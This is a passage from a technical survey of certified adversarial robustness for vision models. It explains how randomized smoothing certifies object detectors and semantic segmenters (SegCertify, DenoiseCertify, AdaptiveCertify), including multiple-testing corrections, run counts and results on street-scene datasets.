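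Some researchers have tried to avoid sampling. *VerifIoU* (2024) computes guaranteed bounds on the IoU by propagating intervals of pixel values through a detector that finds one runway in an image. It leaves non-maximum suppression and YOLO models to future work. Lébé and colleagues mention a later system that certifies a modified YOLOv2 on runway images of 128 by 128 pixels. Other work samples the unmodified YOLO network instead of smoothing it.

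A third approach uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a network's output can change when its input changes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives larger certified radii for smoothed classifiers whose base network has such a bound. LipSSD, a detector built largely from Lipschitz-bounded layers, resists attacks much better than an ordinary detector. On KITTI, the DAG attack left LipSSD at 73.6% and the ordinary detector at 20.9%. But Lébé and colleagues left the part that predicts box edges unconstrained and issue no certificates. They write that nobody has yet certified a Lipschitz-constrained object detector.

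None of these papers reports a certified AP on COCO. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues surveyed certified detection, still gave the method of Chiang and colleagues as their example of smoothing for detectors, and described the field as early-stage. The 4.2% from 2020 therefore appears to be the best certified result on COCO. The most promising way to raise it may be a better denoiser rather than new theory, given how much the denoiser contributed. DnCNN is a small network, and Carlini and colleagues greatly improved the certificates of ImageNet classifiers with a stronger denoiser. Shumitskaya and colleagues trained their denoiser so that the image-quality network would give the same scores as on clean images, and it would be natural to try training one to preserve a detector's boxes in the same way.

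## Pixels: SegCertify on street scenes, with abstention

Pixels are easier to smooth than boxes in one respect, because each pixel keeps its position across noisy runs and its labels can be counted without first sorting the outputs into slots. The difficulty is that a 1,024 by 2,048 frame has 2,097,152 pixels, and a useful certificate has to hold for a large part of them at once. SegCertify (Fischer et al., 2021) handles this by abstaining on pixels where the noisy runs disagree too much.

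They tested it on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities in and around Germany with 19 classes in its standard benchmark, and on Pascal Context, a set of general photographs with 59 classes. (They also certified part labels on 3D point clouds, including under rotation.)

### Two direct approaches that fail

Treating the whole segmentation map as a single label is the simplest approach, and the classifier theorem then applies unchanged, but a single unstable pixel can make the procedure abstain on the entire frame. Two noisy runs vote for the same label only if they agree on every pixel. If one pixel on a kerb comes out as "road" in half of the runs and "sidewalk" in the other half, no complete map can win more than half of the votes, whatever happens at the other 2,097,151 pixels. Under noise a real network has many thousands of such pixels, and practically every run returns a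 different map.

The other direct approach runs the classifier procedure separately at each pixel, which gives each pixel its own class and radius. A certificate for the whole frame has to use the smallest of these radii. If the top class at one pixel has a true share of 0.51, that pixel has a radius of 0.025σ, or 0.006 at σ = 0.25, and the frame's radius can be no larger. If one pixel abstains, the frame has no radius.

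Certifying each pixel separately also creates a multiple-testing problem. Each certificate may be false with probability up to α. At α = 0.001, that allows up to about 2,097 false certificates per frame on average, so there is no useful guarantee that all of them hold at once. Testing every pixel at the stricter level α/N, where N is the number of pixels, restores 99.9% confidence that every certificate in the frame holds. But the stricter test shrinks the radius at every pixel and causes more abstentions, which makes the problem of the weakest pixel worse.

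### One threshold and one radius

SegCertify gives up on certifying every pixel. The user picks a threshold τ of at least one half before seeing the image. Write p_i for the true share of noisy runs in which the base network gives pixel i its most frequent class. If p_i is above τ, the smoothed segmenter returns that class. Otherwise it abstains, and the pixel stays unlabelled. By the classifier theorem every labelled pixel has a radius of at least

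R = σΦ⁻¹(τ),

so this one radius covers all of them together. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75 it is 0.25 × 0.674, or 0.17. A perturbation of that size could change one pixel value by 43 grey levels, or a thousand values by about 1.4 levels each.

With abstention, the kerb pixel goes unlabelled but no longer prevents a certificate for the other pixels. Very stable pixels, however, get a smaller radius than they would individually. A pixel with a share of 0.999 has an individual radius of 0.77, but SegCertify certifies it only to 0.17. Since the radius is fixed in advance, only the number of labelled pixels varies from one image to the next. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the same threshold and theorem to maps that mark which pixels influenced a classifier's decision.

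Fischer and colleagues state their theorem for the thresholded output, claiming that a labelled pixel keeps its label under any perturbation smaller than R. This is slightly too strong, because an attacker can cause abstentions here just as with a classifier. A perturbation close to R in size can lower a share from just above 0.75 to just above one half, which is below τ, but the majority class is certain to stay the same. For the share to stay above 0.75 after a perturbation of size R, it has to start above Φ(2 × 0.674), or 0.91.

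The weaker statement is still enough for a self-driving car. Because distance is symmetric, a label certified on the attacked image is also the majority class on the clean one. An attacker with a budget below R can therefore make the model abstain on pixels, but cannot change a pixel's certified label from "person" to "road".

### The test at each pixel

Nobody knows the true shares, so SegCertify has to decide from a sample which pixels are above τ. As in the classifier procedure, it picks a candidate class from a small first batch of noisy copies, here one for each pixel, and counts the candidate's votes on n new copies. Two further steps take the place of the classifier's confidence bound:

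1. For each pixel, compute a p-value, which is the probability of getting at least as many votes as the candidate did if the true share were exactly τ.
2. Correct for the number of pixels, keep the candidate where the corrected test succeeds, and abstain everywhere else.

All pixels share the same n network runs, so a larger frame does not require more runs. For a pixel with k votes, the p-value is the upper tail of a binomial distribution, the sum of C(n, j) τ^j (1 − τ)^(n−j) over j from k to n.

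The null hypothesis is that the pixel's share is at or below τ. A type I error occurs when the share is at or below τ but the pixel gets enough votes by chance to pass the test, so SegCertify issues an unjustified certificate. A type II error occurs when the share is above τ but the sample is too small to show it, so SegCertify abstains unnecessarily.

Only a type I error makes the output unsound, so SegCertify keeps the probability of any type I error in the frame below α and sets no limit on type II errors, which only leave pixels unlabeled. A wrong candidate from the first batch also leaves its pixel unlabeled unless a type I error occurs, because τ is at least one half and so only the most frequent class can have a share above τ. Many type I errors would be mild, because the pixels most likely to be wrongly certified are those just below the threshold. For example, a pixel with a share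 of 0.74 has a true radius of 0.16, not the 0.17 on its certificate.

With 100 runs and τ = 0.75, a pixel tested alone at α = 0.001 needs 89 agreeing votes. The p-value is about 0.0004 for 89 votes and just over 0.001 for 88.

### Correcting for two million tests

The plainest correction is due to Bonferroni and divides α by the number of tests. For a full frame this gives

0.001 / 2,097,152 ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

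At that level a pixel needs at least 98 of the 100 votes. The p-value is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 98 votes and 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ for 97, which is more than four times that level.

This causes many type II errors. A pixel whose true share is 0.90, well above the threshold of 0.75, gets at least 98 of 100 votes only about once in 500 attempts. A pixel needs a share of about 0.973 to have an even chance of a label. So with 100 runs, the nominal threshold of 0.75 works more like 0.97, but the radius is still the one for 0.75. More runs narrow this gap, and with 1,000 a pixel needs only about 83% of the votes.

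Fischer and colleagues use Holm's correction, which is never stricter than Bonferroni's and usually a little more lenient. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005) describes the steps. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, it stops and abstains on that pixel and all the remaining ones.

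Holm's procedure keeps the chance of even one false certificate at or below α. Suppose that M of the N pixels have a true share at or below τ, so that certifying any of them would be an error. Before the procedure reaches the first of these, it can have certified at most N − M others, so it tests that pixel at a level of at most α/M. Each of the M pixels has a p-value that small with probability at most α/M, so the chance that any of them does is at most α.

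This argument doesn't assume that the pixels are independent, which matters because they all share the same noisy images and neighbours tend to be misclassified together. Lehmann and Romano also proved that raising any of Holm's levels requires an assumption about how the tests depend on one another. For a street scene the levels are probably much stricter than necessary, since a patch of plain road behaves almost like one pixel, but loosening them would require a proof about the network's behaviour under noise.

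Holm's correction makes little difference here. In the example, a pixel with 97 votes passes only after more than 77% of the frame has passed, and a pixel with 96 votes only after more than 97% has. On a typical Cityscapes frame, the correction therefore lowers the threshold from 98 votes to 97. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) uses Bonferroni's correction in its version of the algorithm.

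Tolerating a few false certificates brings a larger gain. Lehmann and Romano define the k-FWER as the probability of k or more false rejections, so k = 1 gives the ordinary familywise error rate (FWER). Testing every pixel at level kα/N keeps the k-FWER at most α, because the expected number of false certificates is then at most kα, and Markov's inequality bounds the probability of k or more by kα/k = α. Lehmann and Romano also give a stepwise version similar to Holm's, and Fischer and colleagues test the idea with various error budgets.

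For the full frame with 100 runs and τ = 0.75, allowing four false pixels lowers the number of votes required only from 98 to 97. Allowing 0.1% of the pixels to be false lowers it to 94, and allowing 1% lowers it to 93. But nobody knows where the false pixels are. In the 0.1% case there can be 2,097 of them, about a 46 by 46 square, and they could well form a patch because errors at neighbouring pixels are correlated. A pedestrian some way down the road is about that size. The relaxation seems reasonable for measuring average accuracy, but for a car it loses the property that made the certificate attractive.

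### How many runs a threshold needs

The smallest possible p-value belongs to a unanimous vote and equals τⁿ. If even that is above the strictest level, no pixel can pass. So the number of runs has to satisfy τⁿ ≤ α/N, which means

n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

For a full frame with α = 0.001, the numerator is 21.5. For a single pixel it is 6.9. Certifying two million pixels instead of one therefore only triples the minimum number of runs:

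| Threshold τ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Least runs, one pixel | Least runs, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 66 | 204 |
| 0.92 | 0.35 | 83 | 258 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 135 | 419 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 688 | 2,136 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 6,905 | 21,454 |

With these minimum numbers of runs, a pixel gets a label only if every run agrees. The minimum grows as 1/(1 − τ) when τ is close to 1, so raising τ from 0.99 to 0.999 takes ten times as many runs and increases the radius by a third.

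The formula explains why certified accuracy collapsed just above τ = 0.92 when Fischer and colleagues raised τ with 300 runs per image. Solving τ³⁰⁰ = α/N gives a ceiling of 0.931. At τ = 0.92, a pixel with one dissenting run can still pass the strictest level. At 0.93, all 300 runs must agree, and at 0.94 even a unanimous vote is not enough. Holm's procedure then fails at its first comparison and abstains on every pixel, including road and sky. This happens because the sample is too small to prove what the threshold requires, not because the network is less stable at 0.94. With 500 runs, the ceiling rises to 0.958.

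Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) ran into the same limit in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. They ran SegCertify on 1,024 by 1,024 Cityscapes images with a target radius of 0.17, choosing the best of six σ values between 0.15 and 0.5. With 120 runs, the best σ was 0.2, and 85% of pixels were correct and certified. With 60 runs, the best σ was 0.4, and only 39% were.

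Most of that drop comes from the formula. To reach a radius of 0.17, the threshold has to be Φ(0.17/σ), so a smaller σ means a higher threshold. Even for a pixel on which every run agrees, this takes at least 95 runs at σ = 0.2 and 62 at σ = 0.3. With 60 runs, the only σ values on their list that can certify anything are 0.4 and 0.5, and at those noise levels the image is hard to recognise. The comparison is a fair test of SegCertify with 60 runs, but the 39% does not measure how well smoothing works on street scenes.

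### Results on Cityscapes and Pascal Context

Fischer and colleagues used HRNetV2, a segmentation network that keeps a high-resolution version of the image's features through all its layers, and trained it on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25. They evaluated 100 images from each dataset with α = 0.001. They report per-pixel accuracy and mean IoU (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class, averaged over all classes, so a rare class such as "rider" counts as much as "road".

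On Cityscapes, with images shrunk to half their width and height and 100 runs, σ = 0.25 gave a radius of 0.17, an accuracy of 0.88 and an abstention rate of 6%. An undefended HRNetV2 has an accuracy of 0.96. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 doubled the radius to 0.34 at little cost, as the slides for the paper show:

| HRNetV2 on Cityscapes at half scale | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
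| Undefended | 0.96 | 0.76 | none |
| Trained on noise, not smoothed | 0.89 | 0.51 | none |
| Smoothed, certified at radius 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 10% |

Most of the loss comes from training on noise, which lowers accuracy by 7 points and cuts mIoU by a third. Certification then lowers accuracy by only 3 more points. Training on noise hurts mIoU much more than accuracy because road, buildings and sky, which fill most of a street scene, are still segmented well under noise, while small classes such as poles, signs and riders are not.

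Accuracy figures for certified segmentation depend on how one treats the unlabelled pixels. Massena and colleagues count every abstention as an error, on the ground that a missing label also hinders whatever system depends on the segmenter. A segmenter that is right on 88% of the pixels it labels and leaves 6% unlabelled scores 83% under that rule. The accuracy of 0.88 that Fischer and colleagues report is a different figure from this metric, and the two should not go into one table. The results of Anani and colleagues, who ran SegCertify again with the same trained network, do divide the correct and certified pixels by all pixels. They used 200 images per dataset at full resolution:

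| Runs and threshold | σ | Radius | Cityscapes: correct and certified | Cityscapes: abstention | Pascal: correct and certified | Pascal: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs, τ = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 89% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| | 0.33 | 0.22 | 81% | 14% | 46% | 31% |
| | 0.50 | 0.34 | 41% | 26% | 15% | 41% |
| 500 runs, τ = 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 86% | 12% | 53% | 30% |
| | 0.33 | 0.54 | 76% | 22% | 40% | 46% |
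| | 0.50 | 0.82 | 36% | 39% | 12% | 59% |

(Anani and colleagues print a radius of 0.52 for σ = 0.33 in the second half. The formula gives 0.54.)

Noise with σ = 0.5 hurts performance badly at full resolution but very little at half scale, likely because shrinking an image averages out half of the noise. If the noise is added before the image is shrunk, the network sees about σ = 0.25, the level it was trained on. At full resolution, it sees twice that level.

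Adding noise or raising the threshold increases the certified radius, and on this network raising the threshold works much better. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 at τ = 0.75 increases the radius to 0.34 but cuts the share of Cityscapes pixels that are both correct and certified from 89% to 41%. Keeping σ at 0.25 and raising τ to 0.95 increases the radius to 0.41 and still certifies 86% of pixels correctly. The higher threshold takes five times as many runs, but a large segmenter is so slow that a frame takes more than a minute at either threshold. A network trained on stronger noise would presumably do better at σ = 0.5.

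The Pascal results are much weaker than the Cityscapes results, mostly because the base network is less accurate on Pascal. The noise-trained HRNetV2 labels only 58% of Pascal pixels correctly on clean images, against 90% on Cityscapes. SegCertify gets 57% at σ = 0.25, one point below the base network. Pascal also has 59 classes and much more varied scenes, so the noisy runs disagree more often and the abstention rate is nearly three times as high.

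Subtracting both columns from 100% gives the share of pixels that are certified but wrong. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.25 this is about 4%, and on Pascal about 23%. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.5 it rises to 33%, because the noise is so strong that the network predicts wrong classes consistently enough to pass the test. You can't detect this from the abstention rate alone, because at σ = 0.5 with τ = 0.75 it is 26%, no worse than in many rows where the labels are mostly right.

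### Where the unlabelled pixels are

Pictures of SegCertify's output show thin unlabelled bands along the outlines of objects, where a small shift in the predicted border changes a pixel's class. Anani and colleagues measured how often SegCertify abstained on boundary pixels, which they defined as those near a change of class in the human-drawn map, using 100 images per dataset. On Cityscapes, it abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels and 5.1% of the others. On Pascal Context, the rates were much closer, at 26.8% and 20.0%.

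The overall abstention rate on those Cityscapes images was 7.3%, which implies that boundary pixels made up about 15% of the frame and about 40% of the abstentions. The other 60% of abstentions were inside objects or in open areas, where a missing label is more of a problem.

Abstention affects small classes most. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.25, the abstention rate is 7% averaged over pixels but 21% averaged over the 19 classes, and the class average rises to 31% with τ = 0.95. The share of pixels that are both correct and certified is 89% averaged over pixels and 65% averaged over classes. This is expected, because a thin object such as a pole or a distant cyclist is nearly all boundary, but these classes are also among those a driver most needs to see.

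Bad weather has a similar effect. Anani and colleagues ran the same network, trained only on Cityscapes, on ACDC, which contains street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75 the abstention rate was 21%, three times the Cityscapes figure, and the class average was 37%. When SegCertify abstains, the noisy runs are often split between classes whose confusion is harmless for driving, such as building and vegetation, but on Cityscapes they are also commonly split between building and person.

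### What a planner can do with an unlabelled pixel

A car's planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, needs some rule for the pixels where SegCertify abstains. At an abstention rate of 6%, a full frame has about 126,000 such pixels. Fischer and colleagues use abstention to keep the rest of the map certified, but they don't address how the map would be used.

The cautious rule is to treat an unlabelled pixel as an obstacle. This does little harm along the edge of the road, where the car should keep some distance from the kerb anyway, but blank patches in the middle of the lane make the car brake. An attacker can create such patches by pushing shares below the threshold. With 100 runs and τ = 0.75, a pixel needs a share of about 0.995 on the clean image to have an even chance of keeping its label against the worst perturbation of size R. An attacker can therefore stop a car that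 brakes for blanks, or hide a pedestrian from one that ignores them. An unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than a missed pedestrian, except on a motorway.

The planner could instead fall back on the majority class and mark it as uncertified. If a pixel's share on the clean image was above τ, its majority class stays the same on any attacked image within R, even where the segmenter now abstains. The planner cannot distinguish these pixels from those that were already doubtful on the clean image, so the fallback label carries no guarantee, but it is still more informative than a blank.

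Waiting for the next frame helps with some pixels, because the noise is new each time. A pixel with a share of 0.973 gets a label in about half of the frames, so some of the blanks will flicker. But if the planner accepts a label as certified whenever it was certified in any of the last ten frames, the chance of a false certificate somewhere rises to as much as ten in a thousand.

Certifying coarser labels may suit a planner better than any of these rules. Anani and colleagues argue that a driving system gains more from a certified statement that a group of pixels is drivable or not than from an abstention, so their algorithm merges classes. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) removes noise from the image before the segmenter runs, so that fewer pixels fall below the threshold.

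## Certifying more pixels by denoising images and by merging classes

Two methods reduce the number of pixels on which SegCertify abstains. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues denoise each noisy copy of the image before segmenting it (*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*). Anani and colleagues merge classes, so that votes for "truck" and "bus" both count as votes for "vehicle".

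### One denoising step at the matching noise level

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. In training it sees clean images x mixed with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation 1, in the form

√ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

and it learns to predict ε. The number ᾱ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so each step has its own noise level.

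Smoothing produces x + σε instead. Multiplying that by √ᾱ gives exactly the mixture the diffusion model expects, provided that σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ. For σ = 1.0 this means ᾱ = 0.5, which is step 258 out of 1,000 in the model that Laousy and colleagues used. Their method, DenoiseCertify, finds the matching step for the chosen σ and then treats every noisy copy as follows:

1. Scale the noisy image by √ᾱ.
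2. Run the diffusion model once to get its estimate ε̂ of the noise.
3. Subtract the estimate, which leaves x + σ(ε − ε̂).
4. Run the segmenter on the result and record its vote at each pixel.

The voting, the threshold τ and Holm's correction are the same as in SegCertify. Both networks are off-the-shelf. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet photographs. The main segmenter is a vision transformer (ViT) with about 570 million parameters, trained only on clean images.

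The certificate still holds because the smoothing theorem makes no assumption about the base network. Scaling, denoising and segmenting together form a larger base network, and the noise added to the camera image is still Gaussian. The noise must be added before denoising. A system that denoised the camera image once and then added noise to the result would certify only against changes to the denoised image. The attacker changes the camera image, and a small change there could greatly change the denoiser's output.

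### Where the 21 points come from

Laousy and colleagues report mean gains of 21 points in accuracy and 14 points in mIoU over SegCertify. They used the same 100 images per dataset as Fischer and colleagues, with 100 runs, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. The table gives the accuracy, with the share of unlabelled pixels in brackets. The HRNet was trained on noise of σ = 0.25.

| Dataset and σ | Radius | SegCertify, HRNet | DenoiseCertify, same HRNet | DenoiseCertify, ViT |
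|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% (11%) | 70% (26%) | 77% (24%) |
| Cityscapes, 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% (40%) | 55% (41%) | 65% (36%) |
| Cityscapes, 1.00 | 0.67 | 6% (31%) | 36% (60%) | 47% (53%) |
| Pascal, 0.25 | 0.17 | 55% (22%) | 47% (27%) | 67% (28%) |
| Pascal, 0.50 | 0.34 | 17% (41%) | 42% (46%) | 54% (40%) |
| Pascal, 1.00 | 0.67 | 8% (13%) | 15% (77%) | 28% (62%) |

The 21-point gain is the average of the six differences between DenoiseCertify with the ViT and SegCertify. At σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, these are −11, +31 and +41 points on Cityscapes, and +12, +37 and +20 on Pascal Context. The average gain at σ = 0.25 is half a point. Nearly all of the gain comes from σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, where SegCertify ran a network on two or four times the noise used to train it. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each noise level for this reason, and the paper doesn't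 include that baseline.

The comparison also holds τ and the number of runs fixed, so SegCertify can reach a larger radius only by adding noise. When Anani and colleagues raised τ instead, SegCertify reached 86% on Cityscapes at radius 0.41. DenoiseCertify with the ViT reaches 65% at radius 0.34, though with a fifth of the runs. SegCertify at half scale also exceeds 65% at radius 0.34. Fischer and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.86 for that setting, and even if this covers only the labelled pixels, about 77% of all pixels were correct and certified.

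Diffusion hasn't been shown to beat a well-configured SegCertify on Cityscapes. The evidence for it is stronger on Pascal Context, where the ViT certifies 67% of pixels correctly at radius 0.17, against 55% to 57% for SegCertify. Most of this gain probably comes from the segmenter, since the ViT labels 85% of Pascal pixels correctly when no noise is added, and the noise-trained HRNet only 53%. The denoiser makes the ViT usable, because a segmenter trained on clean images loses most of its accuracy under noise. An HRNet trained this way gets 97% of Cityscapes pixels right on clean images and 18% under SegCertify at σ = 0.25. With the denoiser in front, it gets 58%.

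DenoiseCertify also certifies the wrong class on fewer pixels than SegCertify. In most of its Cityscapes results, accuracy and abstention add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that the accuracy counts abstentions as errors and that hardly any certified pixel is wrong. On Pascal at σ = 0.25, DenoiseCertify with the ViT certifies the wrong class on about 5% of pixels, against 23% for SegCertify. On Cityscapes at σ = 1.0, SegCertify abstains on fewer pixels than DenoiseCertify but certifies the wrong class on 63% of them all.

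### The 256-pixel bottleneck

The denoiser accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels. DenoiseCertify therefore shrinks each Cityscapes frame to that size, merging every 32 pixels into one, then denoises it and enlarges it again. A pedestrian 24 pixels wide and 60 tall shrinks to 3 by 15. The lost resolution is probably why the ViT's mIoU on Cityscapes is only 0.67 even with σ set to zero, compared with 0.81 for the undefended HRNet.

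Feeding the segmenter a smaller image recovers part of the lost accuracy. With the clean-trained HRNet at σ = 0.25, accuracy on Cityscapes is 58% at full scale, 74% at half scale and 78% at quarter scale, where the segmenter's input of 256 by 512 pixels is close to the resolution of the denoiser's output. The quarter-scale HRNet beats the much larger ViT by 1 point at σ = 0.25 and by 3 points at σ = 0.5. On Pascal, half scale works best for the same reason.

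Resizing may also upset the noise matching. If the resizing averages each group of 32 pixels, it cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √32, from 0.25 to about 0.04. DenoiseCertify chooses the diffusion step from σ alone, so the denoiser would be set for noise nearly six times stronger than what is there, and might well remove real texture. That would lower accuracy, but the certificate would remain sound because the noise is still added to the full-size frame. A denoiser that works at the camera's resolution would remove both problems, and Laousy and colleagues suggest training one.

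### Detail that a denoiser erases or invents

A diffusion model learned to produce plausible images, and a plausible image may lack the object that was actually there. Laousy and colleagues saw this when they ran the denoiser through all the remaining steps instead of once. In one Pascal image with σ = 1.0, a flower pot and a person reading vanished and the furniture changed shape. The full sequence was also worse on every measure:

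| σ | Cityscapes, one step | Cityscapes, all steps | Pascal, one step | Pascal, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% (24%) | 70% (33%) | 67% (28%) | 61% (34%) |
| 0.50 | 65% (36%) | 52% (50%) | 54% (40%) | 46% (49%) |
| 1.00 | 47% (53%) | 29% (73%) | 28% (62%) | 14% (75%) |

Denoising in one step returns roughly the average of the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, so an ambiguous object comes out blurred. Denoising in many steps produces a single possible image, but each step adds fresh noise, so two noisy copies of the same scene can come back with different objects, which splits the votes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) attributes the underperformance of multi-step denoising for ImageNet classifiers to the added variance. Taking a majority over five denoised versions of each noisy image raised certified accuracy there but lowered accuracy on clean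 images.

After one-step denoising, the image still differs from the clean one by σ(ε − ε̂), the error in the noise estimate multiplied by σ (step 3 above). Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) start from this difference in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Because of it, the network that receives the denoised images sees inputs unlike those it was trained on, a mismatch called covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the distance between each original and its denoised copy, both in pixel values and with a measure of perceived similarity, and both distances grew steadily with σ.

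Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned their classifier on denoised images to make up for this. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune on the worst ones. For each training image they draw random noise, nudge it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train on the result. On ImageNet, with 10,000 runs per image, certified accuracy changed as follows:

| Radius | Classifier as trained | Fine-tuned on random denoised images | Fine-tuned on the worst cases |
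|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

These percentages come from 100 images, so the 1-point difference at radius 2.0 is a single image, but the improvement at the other radii is consistent. On the smaller datasets, as on Cityscapes, networks trained directly on noise do better than denoising at small radii and worse at large ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best method without a denoiser certified 99.0% of images at radius 0.25, against 95.4% for Hedayatnia and colleagues. At radius 1.25, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified more, 92.0% against 88.3%.

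The method isn't specific to classifiers, so fine-tuning a segmenter in the same way looks like the natural next experiment. The gains would be limited, because a segmenter can learn to recognise a pedestrian the denoiser has blurred but not one it has replaced with background. Training the denoiser to preserve the segmenter's output might help more with small objects, though retraining a diffusion model takes a lot of compute.

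In driving, erasure by the denoiser is an accuracy problem rather than a vulnerability to attack. If a pedestrian's pixels are certified as "person", no perturbation within the radius can make the denoiser remove the pedestrian from the majority vote. But if the denoiser removes the pedestrian from nearly every noisy copy of the clean frame, those pixels get a valid certificate for "road". The Cityscapes averages can't rule this out, because a pedestrian of 46 by 46 pixels covers only 0.1% of the frame, which is lost in rounding. The mIoU, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, is 0.41 with the ViT and 0.59 with SegCertify at σ = 0.25.

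### Certifying "vehicle" when "truck" is uncertain

Anani and colleagues count votes for broader classes instead of denoising the images. Suppose 100 noisy runs label a pixel on the side of a truck "truck" 70 times, "bus" 29 times and "building" once. On a full Cityscapes frame with τ = 0.75, a label needs 98 votes, so SegCertify abstains, but the merged class "vehicle" has 99 votes and meets the threshold.

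Their algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, takes a class hierarchy that the user defines beforehand. The hierarchy is a tree whose finest level holds the dataset's own classes and whose higher levels hold groups of them. On Cityscapes, "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and then to "dynamic obstacle", while "person" and "rider" belong to "human". The only parent of "road" is the root, "everything", which the algorithm never uses, so merging does not help with the kerb pixel whose label switches between "road" and "sidewalk".

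Merging labels, like denoising, is one more operation inside the base network, so the theorem and the radius carry over unchanged.

The same votes could be used to certify a larger radius instead of leaving fewer pixels blank. If a pixel's true vote shares are 0.80 for "truck" and 0.18 for "bus", then at σ = 0.25 "truck" can be certified to a radius of 0.21, and the merged class "vehicle" to 0.51.

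### Choosing the level without spoiling the test

The algorithm needs a level for each pixel. Trying several labels on the final votes and reporting whichever passes would give it several chances to issue a false certificate, so AdaptiveCertify picks the level from the first batch of noisy copies, along with the candidate class:

1. Run the segmenter on 10 noisy copies and average the scores it gives each class at each pixel.
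2. Take the margin between the top two classes. A small margin sends the pixel to a coarser level.
3. Fix the candidate label as the top class's parent at that level.
4. Run the segmenter on n new noisy copies, convert each vote to its parent at the pixel's level, and test the candidate's count against τ with Bonferroni's correction.

AdaptiveCertify chooses the level and the candidate before drawing the second batch, so step 4 is an ordinary binomial test with the usual guarantee. Merging labels can never lower the pixel's count, so AdaptiveCertify never abstains more often than SegCertify would on the same samples with the same correction.

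The margin cutoffs came from a grid search over more than 60 settings, scored on the first 100 test images of each dataset. The main results cover the first 200 images, so half of them were also used for tuning. This doesn't affect the certificates, and because there are three cutoffs per dataset, the averages probably overstate performance only slightly.

Using a separate batch is safe, but it loses information because the margin is the difference between scores, not votes. If a network gives "truck" 0.55 and "bus" 0.35 on every noisy copy, it votes "truck" every time. But the margin of 0.20 is below the Cityscapes cutoff of 0.25, so the pixel is needlessly labelled "vehicle".

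A stricter use of the votes would fix this. It would choose the candidate class and its chain of parents from the first batch, test every level of the chain on the same n votes with the same cutoff, and output the finest label that passes. Testing several levels needs no extra correction because the counts are nested, so every vote for "truck" is also a vote for "vehicle". Any false certificate must be at or below the coarsest level whose true share is at most τ. If a finer label reaches 98 votes, this level has at least 98 as well. The chance of a false certificate at the pixel is therefore no more than the chance that this one level passes, which is at most α/N. The procedure has no cutoffs to tune and never gives a coarser label than necessary. It would also give the planner every certified label for a pixel at once.

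### A score for partial answers

Certified accuracy cannot compare the two algorithms, because labelling every pixel "obstacle" would score very well. Anani and colleagues instead define certified information gain (CIG). A pixel that is certified and correct earns

1 − log G / log K,

where K is the number of classes in the dataset and G is the number of them that the certified label covers. A blank or wrong pixel earns nothing, and CIG is the average over all pixels. A fine label earns 1, so for SegCertify CIG equals the share of pixels that are correct and certified. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, a label that covers two classes earns 0.76, one that covers six earns 0.39, and one that covers fifteen earns 0.08.

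CIG depends on how many classes a label merges, not on which ones, so merging "person" with "rider" lowers it as much as merging "wall" with "fence". It also depends on the size of the label set. On COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, a label that merges two classes has a CIG of 0.87.

### Results on four datasets

All runs use the noise-trained HRNetV2, α = 0.001 and 200 images per dataset. Each cell gives the percentage of pixels that SegCertify leaves unlabelled, followed by the percentage for AdaptiveCertify.

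| Runs and τ | σ | Cityscapes | ACDC | Pascal Context | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs, 0.75 | 0.25 | 7 → 5 | 21 → 16 | 20 → 16 | 20 → 13 |
| | 0.33 | 14 → 10 | 27 → 22 | 31 → 26 | 28 → 18 |
| | 0.50 | 26 → 15 | 26 → 18 | 41 → 36 | 45 → 32 |
| 500 runs, 0.95 | 0.25 | 12 → 9 | 29 → 25 | 30 → 26 | 31 → 25 |
| | 0.33 | 22 → 18 | 39 → 34 | 46 → 41 | 41 → 33 |
| | 0.50 | 39 → 28 | 39 → 31 | 59 → 55 | 61 → 50 |

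AdaptiveCertify leaves fewer pixels uncertified in every setting. At σ = 0.25, the improvement is largest on COCO-Stuff, presumably because many of its 171 classes are near-synonyms, such as "dirt", "gravel" and "sand". On COCO-Stuff, toasters gain the most, with the certified share of their pixels rising by 65 percentage points.

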